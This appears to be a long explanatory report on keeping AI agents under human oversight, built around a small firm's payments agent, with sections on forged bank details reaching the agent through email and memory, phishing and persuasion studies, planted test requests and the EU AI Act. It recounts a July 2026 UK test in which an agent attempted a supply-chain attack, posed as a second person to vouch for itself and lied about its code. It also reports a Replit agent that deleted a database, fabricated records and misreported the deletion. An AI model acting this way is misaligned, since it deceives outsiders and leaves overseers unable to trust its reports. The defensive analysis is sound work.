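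The researchers emphasize an "expert's paradox", in which people with technical expertise noticed attacks less often than others. They suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but take for granted how the agent produced it. In the task where the agent recommended a malicious code package, experts who saw only the opening notice never detected the attack, while others did 8.1% of the time. The overall gaps in the table are small enough to be due to chance, so the results support only the weaker claim that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

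### Explanations, manner and track record

A fluent explanation gives the office manager something to check, but it can also make her feel that no more checking is needed. A reasonable-looking process had that effect on some people in Microsoft's browser studies. Some explanations are also false. According to Help Net Security, the Replit agent that deleted a live database also made up thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. A user who believed that would have stopped trying to recover the data.

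Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that researchers have promoted explanations partly to raise trust and support adoption. A false explanation can raise trust just as effectively as a true one. None of this evidence isolates the effect of fluency. That would require an experiment that gives two groups the same false advice but gives only one group a polished explanation.

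The evidence about a friendly or human manner is the weakest. Li and colleagues cite research holding that people unconsciously apply social rules to computers, but they did not vary how friendly their agents were. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen draws on AISI studies with nearly 100,000 participants to argue that AI systems can persuade and deceive people, but this concerns influence in general more than tone. Friendliness probably matters more when a chatbot asks a lonely person for personal details than when an office manager reads a list of invoices. The owner of a payments agent may as well give it a plain style, since this has no real downside, but the benefit is likely to be small.

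The older experiments on complacency give better support to the idea that a record of past success makes people less careful. Participants in Li and colleagues' study described something similar. One said, "I only checked the first few things if they matched", and trusted the agent after that. But those sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so they can't show how a year of correct payments would affect someone. The security company Snyk warns in a lesson that success counters and green ticks on the screen strengthen the effect. This is plausible, but the lesson offers no data.

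An attacker can also build a good record on purpose, so that users who rely on it will install a malicious update. Help Net Security describes an add-on for agents, postmark-mcp, whose makers released fifteen clean versions before releasing a sixteenth with one added line that sent data out.

### Checks that fail together

The office manager might well be suspicious of Northgate's new account and try to check it. What she learns depends on where the answer comes from:

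| Check | Where the answer comes from | Result if the details are forged |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number with the invoice | The attacker's attachment | They match |
| Ask the agent whether the change is genuine | The attacker's email | It probably confirms the change |
| Have a second model read the same emails | The attacker's email | It probably agrees |
| Ring the number printed on the invoice | The attacker | The attacker confirms the change |
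| Look up past payments at the bank | The bank's records | The account is new, as the email said it would be |
| Ring the number in the signed contract | Northgate's accounts clerk | The clerk gives a different number |

The first four checks all trace back to the same attacker, so a forgery that passes one will tend to pass the rest. If each check misses 40% of forgeries, all four together could still miss 40% in the worst case, whereas four independent checks would miss only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. When a forgery passes all four, the user has spent more time and feels surer of a wrong answer. The bank's records are independent of the attacker, but they don't show whether a change is genuine or forged.

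The call to Northgate works because the phone number dates from before the attack and the clerk who answers knows which account Northgate uses. It works even if the attacker has broken into Northgate's mailbox. Both of the usual email checks fail in that case, because the sender's address is genuine and any reply goes to the attacker.

The call can still fail. If the office manager asks the agent for Northgate's phone number, she is again relying on the attacker's email. If she reads out the new account number and asks whether it is right, a busy clerk may just agree, so she should ask the clerk to read it to her. The call also won't help if someone at Northgate is part of the fraud. But the calls take little time. If ten suppliers change banks in a year, calling each for three minutes takes half an hour in total.

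Many agents keep a long-term memory of facts from earlier sessions, so the forged number can also outlast the email. Princeton's AI blog warns that one falsehood planted in that memory could shape every later decision. A month later, the bookkeeper might ask the agent for Northgate's account number and get the forged one without ever seeing the email. The blog recommends that money transfers never depend on memory alone, and suggests a fixed rule requiring the user's explicit approval each time. The office manager gave her approval in this example, so the rule also needs a check outside the agent. After any such fraud, the owner should clear the false entry from both the agent's memory and the supplier list.

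### Marking what came from outside

Developers can mark outside content for the model or for the person, but neither is a complete defence. For the model, they can label an email, for example, as data to read rather than instructions to follow. This may reduce the number of successful attacks, but models don't reliably treat the email that way.

Marking outside content for the user means showing her which parts of the agent's advice came from a stranger. This is hard for a summary, because the model has put everything in its own words. It is much easier for details such as account numbers, phone numbers and links, because an ordinary program can search the company's emails for them and add a source line like the one in the rewritten approval request.

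Li and colleagues recommend showing sources in this way but did not test it. Their results suggest that a general caution that AI can make mistakes will do very little, since only 24% of participants noticed the message at the start. Warnings can also backfire. Participants who missed an attack often reported more trust in agents if they had seen the reminders or alerts, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The office manager might likewise assume that advice without a mark is safe. The mark should therefore state a fact about the source and not rate the risk, because a "low risk" label could encourage her to stop checking.

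### Limits on what the agent may ask people to do

Owners usually restrict what an agent can do, but they can also restrict what it may ask of its users. The company's agent has no good reason to ask anyone to:

- enter or change bank details
- reveal a password or a login code
- install software or run a command
- loosen the agent's own permissions
- contact someone using details that the agent supplies

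Software can enforce part of this by recognising account numbers and links by their format and withholding them from the agent's messages. It can't recognise every way of asking for a password, so the owner also needs a rule that staff never use an account number, follow a link or give out a password on the agent's advice alone.

Such a rule has an advantage over telling people to watch for deception, which Li and colleagues' participants rarely spotted. The office manager only has to recognise that the agent has raised a change of bank details, which is obvious, and follow the same procedure every time. She doesn't have to work out whether the email is forged. The study didn't test whether staff would still follow the rule after a hundred genuine changes.

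Genuine changes to bank details still have to go through. When an email mentions new details, the agent can report only that Northgate may have changed banks. The office manager then calls the phone number in the contract and enters the bank details that Northgate's clerk reads out, without having seen the details in the email.

For large suppliers, the owner could have the bank require a second person to confirm any new account. That person must make a separate call. If the owner confirms the change because the agent's summary supports it, or because the office manager has already checked it, the second signature adds no further check.

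## When an agent deceives people outside the deployment

The call to Northgate depends on an accounts clerk. If an agent contacts her directly, none of the protections described so far cover her. A criminal could use an agent to deceive her, but a British government test in July 2026 showed that an agent may also deceive strangers without being told to.

### The AISI test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. The public can't use the models in that configuration.

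In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to Willison's (2026) description of the timeline in AISI's technical report. A Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words connected with its challenge and found a real project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who use it. The agent submitted malicious code to the project, presented as a fix for a crash, emailed both maintainers under invented names and sent files through a transfer service. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools.

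Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a public warning that it contained malware. According to NDTV's Reuters story, *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, the agent replied that the change was harmless, then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree with itself and press the maintainer to accept the change. A summary of the model's reasoning, quoted by Willison, shows that it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would look independent. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent replaced its malicious code with a new variant while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

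AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team ended every run within an hour, but the activity had started on 25 July, so the agents had been acting on the open internet for up to three days.

AISI has found no resulting harm, and GitHub suspended the false accounts. AISI says it is still investigating with both developers and intends to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a few days earlier, and Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. It is hard to believe that the AISI incident was one, because Reuters checked Demir's account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

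### What the incident says about other agents

The figures imply that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These aren't reliable rates, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the description was correct. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

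It is also unclear whether the agent knew that it was deceiving real people. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, it judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. What the agent believed made no difference to Demir, but it matters for predicting how agents will behave elsewhere, because an agent that lies only to people it believes are part of a test might behave better in an office.

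Willison finds the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing classifiers, but AISI says it did not anticipate their extent or severity. The set-up allowed the agent to reach real people, but that doesn't explain why it invented a colleague to vouch for its code. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend.

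AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, but there are some reports of agents pressuring people in ordinary use. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes research that collected cases of systems trying to influence or pressure their users, and mentions an agent called Rathbun that acted in public.

### Who stopped the malicious code

AISI's summary says that a human maintainer caught and refused the malicious code, and The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) also credits the maintainer, but Reuters credits Demir. The archived messages and the technical report's timeline resolve most of this disagreement. They show that Demir publicly identified the malware and that the maintainer, who created the project, eventually agreed with him and rejected the update "for security reasons". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue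 Mythos 5 agent* (2026) accurately says that Demir "helped stop" the attack.

Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", and he nearly backed down. He then asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code, and it confirmed his suspicion.

That check worked because Demir had the code, which was malicious whatever the two accounts said about it. But asking a model also has a risk. The agent had planted instructions for AI tools that might review its change, and these could have misled the model too. Running the code in an isolated environment is a stronger test. Someone who suspected this code did so, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, which shows why nobody should run suspicious code on an ordinary computer.

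Chance also played a part, since Demir happened to pick this project while looking for ways to improve his CV after more than 20 internship rejections. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### The XZ Utils attack

People have carried out the same kind of deception without AI agents. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to appoint another maintainer. He replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby.

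Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more authority. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door that could have let an attacker into many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it the following month while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual.

In both cases, extra accounts made one party's pressure look like the opinion of several people. But the XZ attacker was far more skilful. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust with good work, whereas the test agent picked the wrong project, had no history there and failed within days. The AISI incident is therefore poor evidence that an agent could repeat the XZ attack today.

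Agents reduce the effort an attacker needs for each attempt. Someone who spends two years on one maintainer has to choose the target carefully, but someone with many agents can approach hundreds of projects at once. If just one maintainer in 200 would give in, and each decides independently, an attacker who approaches 500 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a specialist in supply-chain security, told Reuters that agents could dramatically increase the scale of such attempts.

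Agents are also persistent. A person whose malware has just been exposed in public might give up, but the test agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. Agents can also run many identities at once, because software can easily track what each invented colleague has said and when, while a human fraudster has to remember it. Maintainers should therefore give no weight to the number of strangers who support a change, since the same agent or person may control all of their accounts.

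### Clicks on targeted phishing emails

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get someone to click a link, reveal a password or open a harmful file. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Experiments on spear phishing mostly count clicks. A click shows that the recipient gave the message some attention and trust, but not that they went on to hand over anything valuable.

In an early phishing experiment by Heiding and other researchers, emails written by GPT-4 got click rates of up to 44%, while the best human-written ones reached 79%. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) then described a tool that searched for information about each of 101 volunteers, wrote them a personalized email and sent it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published the journal version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models'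 ability to automate spear phishing*.

In the largest test of personalised emails, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Given only a person's email address, their software read the first five search results, built a profile and wrote a message.

| Share who clicked | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
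|---|---:|---:|
| Generic phishing emails | 12% | 3.9% |
| Emails personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Emails by human experts (first study) or personalised by hand (second) | 54% | 24.2% |

Personalisation helped in both studies, but they disagree about whether AI matches people at phishing. Heiding and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group, so the true rate behind their measured 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Their volunteers had signed up for "targeted marketing emails" and had supplied their affiliation and field of work, which probably raised the click rates and certainly helped the tool find them. Heiding and colleagues also used commercial models from 2024, while Czybik and colleagues ran freely available models on their own computers and did not try to optimise the attack. They regard their 10% as a conservative lower bound.

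Even a 10% click rate would be a serious problem for the company in the example. If its twelve employees clicked at the same rates as the people at the university, and each decided independently, the chance of at least one clicking would be 38% for a generic email, 72% for one personalised by AI and 96% for one personalised by hand.

The AI's emails were less effective than the handwritten ones but much cheaper. Czybik and colleagues put the cost at about three cents an email, though their budget of $150 for 3,310 people comes to 4.5 cents. At 4.5 cents an email and a 10% click rate, each click costs 45 cents. A person who earns £18 an hour and spends ten minutes on each email would cost about £12 per click, even at the higher click rate of 24.2%. A criminal who used to reserve personalized emails for rich targets can now afford to send them to a bookkeeper. Staying out of public view offers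 limited protection, because people with a low or medium amount of public information clicked most often.

A third study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), asked participants how suspicious emails seemed instead of counting clicks. They rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personal ones tended to seem less suspicious, so a correct detail about the recipient's work is not evidence that a message is genuine.

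Models can also help detect phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But according to the 2024 version of the paper, the test set contained 363 phishing emails and only 18 legitimate ones, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. That would make the filter very annoying in a busy inbox.

### Beliefs and donations

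Changing someone's mind in a conversation is harder than getting them to click a link. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

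The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

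The fourth experiment measured how much money participants gave away after the conversation. They could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when measured again five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. This fading would matter a great deal in an election, but it offers little protection against fraud, because an attacker needs a maintainer to accept malicious code only once.

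The experiments differ from the situation of Northgate's clerk. Participants had agreed to a conversation, the cause was good, and the most they could lose was a pound. They had no procedure to follow and little reason to investigate. The results make it likely that an agent could wear down someone who tries to settle a request by arguing with it, but they don't show how often an agent could get an employee to break a firm rule, such as never changing bank details without a phone call.

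### Staff who can reset a password

Some outsiders can grant access to the company's systems. An IT contractor manages the example company's email accounts, so a stranger who persuades the contractor to reset the office manager's password can read her email and send replies in her name.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, described such an attack in a lawsuit filed in July 2025. In August 2023, a caller pretending to be a Clorox employee phoned the company's help desk, which the IT company Cognizant ran. Clorox alleges that the staff reset passwords and login protections without checking who was calling, and that this caused about $380 million in damage. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity.

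The caller was a person, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, so neither the call nor the study shows how convincing an agent would be on the phone. But many help desks also take requests by email or chat, where an agent can easily imitate a locked-out employee in a hurry.

The company's own agent could also deceive the contractor. Suppose it can't finish a task because the owner has blocked the payroll files. If it can email the contractor, it might ask for access and falsely claim that the owner has agreed. The contractor should treat any message from the agent like one from a stranger, and widen its permissions only after calling the owner. That way, a convincing email isn't enough to get around the "never" rule on payroll files.

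### Defences for people who never chose to deal with an agent

The best defence is to base the decision on something the sender can't fake. For a maintainer, this means judging the code and ignoring who seems to have written or endorsed it. In the XZ Utils attack, part of what activated the back door was in the release package but not in the public source code, so someone also has to check that the package people download matches the code that reviewers read.

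A second maintainer helps if both people review the change separately, especially since reviewers tend to comment less on agents' code as they get used to it. But Jia Tan had become a maintainer, so a project that appoints someone under pressure may let the attacker provide the second approval. New maintainers could start without the power to publish releases. Many small projects have only one maintainer. A volunteer in that position can take more time instead, for example by leaving a change unmerged for a month, and companies that depend on the project can offer paid help rather than complain.

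Help-desk staff and accounts clerks can do the equivalent by calling back on a number they already have. The contractor should ring the office manager on the number in the staff records before he resets her password, even if the person asking knows her job title and her line manager's name. Czybik and colleagues' software could collect such details for a few cents. If the request concerns an account that controls other accounts, a second person should make a separate call.

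People also need permission to refuse without arguing. Demir's doubts came from reading the agent's counterarguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion increased with the number of claims. Explaining a refusal also shows an attacker what to change in the next version. A project can publish a rule that maintainers may close any request without giving a reason, and that when someone reports malware, they will close the change first and discuss it later. Some honest contributors will lose time, but they can submit their work again.

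Northgate's clerk needs the same backing from her employer. She should be able to answer "we only do this by phone" and ignore the next six emails. If her manager criticises her when an impatient customer complains, she will learn to make exceptions.

None of this stops every attempt. Heiding and colleagues doubt that awareness training protects well enough against AI-written phishing. BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute involved in the larger phishing study, recommends assuming that attackers will eventually get into some accounts and planning for it. For the example company, that means a stolen email password shouldn't also give access to the bank account.

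### What deployers owe to outsiders

People outside the deployment can defend themselves only up to a point, and they gain nothing from someone else's agent. The deployer is much better placed to prevent the harm, starting by limiting whom the agent can reach. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends human approval for external communications, the minimum permissions for each task and a way to shut the agent down immediately.

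The owner of the example company can go further, because his agent needs little outside contact. The software can let the agent write only from one company mailbox, and only to addresses on a customer and supplier list that the agent can't edit. It should also block the agent from creating accounts on other sites and using file-transfer services. These limits would have stopped most of what the test agent did, but an agent that chases Northgate for a missing credit note could still pester or mislead the clerk. The owner can have the office manager take over after two unanswered emails. He can also have the software end the exchange as soon as the clerk refuses.

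Recipients should also be told that they are dealing with an AI agent. The company's mail system can add a line to each message saying that an agent wrote it, on whose behalf, and how to reach a person. The system has to add the line because an agent trying to deceive someone would leave it out. Disclosure won't make the message much less persuasive, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. But it does give the recipient someone to complain to. Demir, who thought he was dealing with a human hacker, had no way of knowing that AISI could have switched the agent off.

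Monitoring has to look for deception as well as unusual network traffic. The agent's use of Tor triggered the alert at AISI, so an agent that lied over an ordinary connection might have continued longer. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test. A company's software could hold any message in which the agent signs with a person's name, claims that someone has approved a request, or writes again to someone who has refused. Jungco also recommends tamper-resistant logs that include changes of identity.

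If an agent deceives someone, the deployer should tell them quickly and remove whatever the agent left behind. AISI worked with GitHub to delete material from the incident and notify the users the agent had contacted. The clean-up also protects against later agents, which might otherwise find and use the accounts and instructions the first agent left.

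## Testing whether the human safeguards work

The owner of the example company now has a rewritten approval request, a daily check of held payments and a rule about bank details, but he doesn't know whether any of them works. His logs contain too few harmful requests for him to tell what the office manager catches, so he has to add some himself. These planted actions are requests that she should refuse, mixed in with the real ones, and they do nothing even if she approves them.

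### A test procedure

A planted action might be a payment to an account Northgate has never used, or an email that would send the customer list to a stranger. The owner could run the test like this:

1. Write planted actions for each kind of harm that matters, and have a second person judge them with plenty of time. If that person can't tell that a request is wrong, the request lacks information and the owner should fix that first.
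2. Have software insert them at random times, on busy and quiet days, in the morning and late in the afternoon.
3. Record whether the office manager approves each one, puts it off or refuses it as suspicious.
4. Tell her as soon as she has answered that it was a test, and which detail was wrong.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the agent's model, its permissions, the layout of the requests or the person who approves them.

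Some tests should take place during busy periods. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

The bank must never receive a planted payment. The software can give each one a marker that neither the office manager nor the agent can see, and discard the request whether or not she approves it. The payee's account number should belong to the company itself, in case the software fails to discard a request. Northgate's clerk will get a puzzling phone call if the office manager checks properly, so the owner should either ask Northgate's permission beforehand or invent a supplier whose phone number reaches a colleague.

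Someone should keep a register of the tests, so that nobody dismisses a real fraud as an exercise. Anyone who receives a report from the office manager should treat it as real until the register shows it was about a test.

This procedure tests only what happens at the approval screen. To test the whole path, the owner should first connect the agent to copies of the supplier list and the payment system. The owner can then send a forged invoice to the shared inbox and see how the agent handles it. Afterwards, the owner should clear the forged details from the agent's memory.

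Staff should know that tests take place, what the owner records and who sees those records, but not when the tests will happen. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports that employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, knew about its simulated phishing emails but not their dates. The organisation assured them that the results would not affect their jobs, and the researchers received only anonymous data. A company with only one approver can't make her results anonymous, so the promise that they won't affect her job matters more.

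### What airports found

Airports have long tested screeners by projecting images of weapons onto scans of bags, a method known as threat image projection. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the weapon was a test image. If it was, the system removes the image and she examines the bag again.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

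The projected images also overstated how well screeners detect threats. Screeners found 79% of the covert items but a higher share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of projected images shouldn't be expected to detect 90% of real threats.

One likely reason is that some of the images look artificial. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of one airport's images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger say in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. Screeners' familiarity with the images may also matter. The European airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. Scores there rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to know the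 images.

The office manager might similarly learn that planted payments come in round sums or arrive on the hour. The owner can make them harder to recognise as tests by copying real requests, changing one detail and using each copy only once. After a test, he can ask her whether she recognised it as a test before she saw what was wrong. If she often did, her score is weak evidence of how well she would catch real fraud.

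Screeners may also assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected image. If the office manager refuses a payment as suspicious and the software replies that it wasn't a test, she may have found a real fraud, so the reply should lead to an investigation.

Planting test requests also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If the office manager gets 100 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful, adding one planted request a day raises the share she should refuse from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 84. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so her catch rate would probably fall if the tests stopped. The owner should either keep planting requests at a steady rate or assume the measured catch rate is probably too high.

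### What 20 planted actions can show

Suppose the office manager catches 12 of 20 planted actions. The best estimate of her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If her true rate were 36%, she would catch 12 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 81%, she would catch 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If 50 harmful requests reach her in a year, she could miss somewhere between 10 and 32 of them.

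More tests narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Planted actions | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

Even a perfect score leaves a lot of room for misses. If her true miss rate is *m*, the chance that she misses none of 30 planted actions is:

(1 − *m*)³⁰

This equals 5% when *m* is 9.5%, so a clean run of 30 is still compatible with a miss rate of about 10%. For any clean run, the highest compatible miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. To show that she misses fewer than 1%, the owner would need about 300 planted actions without a miss.

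These calculations assume that every planted action is equally hard to catch and that one answer doesn't affect the next, but some kinds of harm are harder to see and she gets feedback after each test. The 12 catches might be 11 out of 14 wrong amounts and only one out of six forged bank details. Her overall rate would then depend mostly on how many of each kind the owner chose to plant. For the forged details alone, the interval would run from under 1% to 64%, which is nearly useless. Most of the actions he plants should therefore be of the kind that would cost the company most.

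Showing that a change has helped takes even more tests. If the office manager catches 12 of 20 planted actions before the owner rewrites the requests and 16 of 20 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 60% to 80%, the owner would need about 80 planted actions before the change and 80 after it. At one per working day, that would take around eight months.

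Most small companies won't manage this, but a short test can still show that a safeguard barely works. If a reviewer catches only two of 20 test cases, the upper limit on her catch rate is 32%, and the owner has good reason to take the agent off payments that week.

A company with several approvers can pool their results to judge the approval step as a whole, but judging individuals is much harder. In psychology, *reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from luck. In the airport data, roughly 100 tests per screener were needed for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for the person, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324 tests per screener, depending on the half-year.

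Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described the effect of adding tests well:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

Here *k* is the new number of tests divided by the old number. In the first half-year, 93 tests gave a reliability of 0.7. For 20 tests, the formula gives about 0.33, which means two thirds of the variation between colleagues' scores would have been luck. An owner who disciplined the lowest scorer after 20 tests would often discipline the wrong person. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data over time and using a large set of test items that represent the real threats.

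### What else to record

An approver who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so the owner also needs to count false refusals, where the office manager rejects a legitimate request as suspicious. Refusals for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to pay next week, shouldn't count. The airport study had no usable false-alarm rate because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as containing too much liquid.

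*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, suggests setting a capacity limit for each reviewer, defined as the most work a person can sustain in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long each decision takes, how often reviewers override or escalate, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

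Suppose the office manager reviews 100 requests a day, of which 12 need a three-minute phone call and the other 88 take 20 seconds each. That is about 65 minutes of work. If the owner has given her an hour for it, either the queue grows by about five minutes' work every day or she starts to hurry. A short queue can therefore be a bad sign, and the owner should look at it together with the manager's decision times. If the queue stays short while the calls disappear from the phone log, the manager has probably stopped making them.

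Reid and colleagues also list the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo what it has done. The owner can test this with a drill. He gives the agent a long job on copied files, has it start deleting some of them without telling the office manager beforehand, and measures the time from the first wrong deletion to the last. She should then restore the files, because an untested backup may not work.

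One suggested test for people who check finished work is to choose completed jobs at random and ask the reviewer to reconstruct what happened, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. A bookkeeper, for example, could do this with three payments a month. If she can't explain where an account number came from, the records lack the detail she needs to review the payments.

Reid and colleagues say these controls could in principle help, but do not claim that trials have proven them. Planted tests have the strongest support, which comes from their use in airports. Anthropic's study of planted dangerous commands shows that the method also works with agents, but the researchers did not try to improve how people performed. Capacity limits address a problem for which there is good evidence, the decline of attention under load, but a direct test would compare approvers who have a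 limit with approvers who don't.

### What training achieves

If the office manager catches too few planted actions, the owner may want to send her for training. The best evidence about such training comes from phishing, where employees also have to spot deceptive messages while doing other work.

Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a simulated email saw a training page. The pages gave either general advice or advice about that email, presented either as text to read or as questions to answer. The fifth group saw only an error message.

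Trained employees' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average, though the effect is probably real because the groups were large and random. If training cut the click rate at the example company from 10% to 8.3%, the chance that at least one of its twelve employees clicked on a given email would fall from 72% to 65%. The organisation's compulsory annual security course did no better. Employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

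The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Similarly, an owner who plants harder actions in spring than in autumn could see a large improvement even though nobody has got any better. Drawing both rounds at random from the same collection helps avoid this.

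More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the interactive sessions may have taught them something, because people who finished the text-only pages showed no such benefit. But the interactive sessions took more effort to finish, so the employees who completed them may already have been more careful.

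Many earlier studies found that training works well. Ho and colleagues attribute part of the difference to where those studies took place. Laboratory volunteers had agreed to be trained, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on it. Some studies in real organisations found that people clicked less over time but had no untrained group for comparison, so the later emails may have been easier to spot. A study of 19,000 employees also reported a benefit, but it relied on a statistical model because the training was not randomly assigned.

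Randomised experiments in workplaces have been less encouraging. One with 14,000 employees found that those who got the training did worse than those who didn't, and an older one found no significant difference. In a later, smaller study, training helped a little, but so did emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that attacks happen.

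None of this research involved approval requests. Planted actions have one advantage over phishing training, which shows the training page only to people who click on the test. The office manager can get feedback on every planted action, including those she catches. Feedback may have helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but the owner can't assume it will help the office manager, and a course's effect on her catch rate is likely to be too small for him to measure.

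### What Article 14 requires

Some organisations will have a legal duty to arrange human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
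- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

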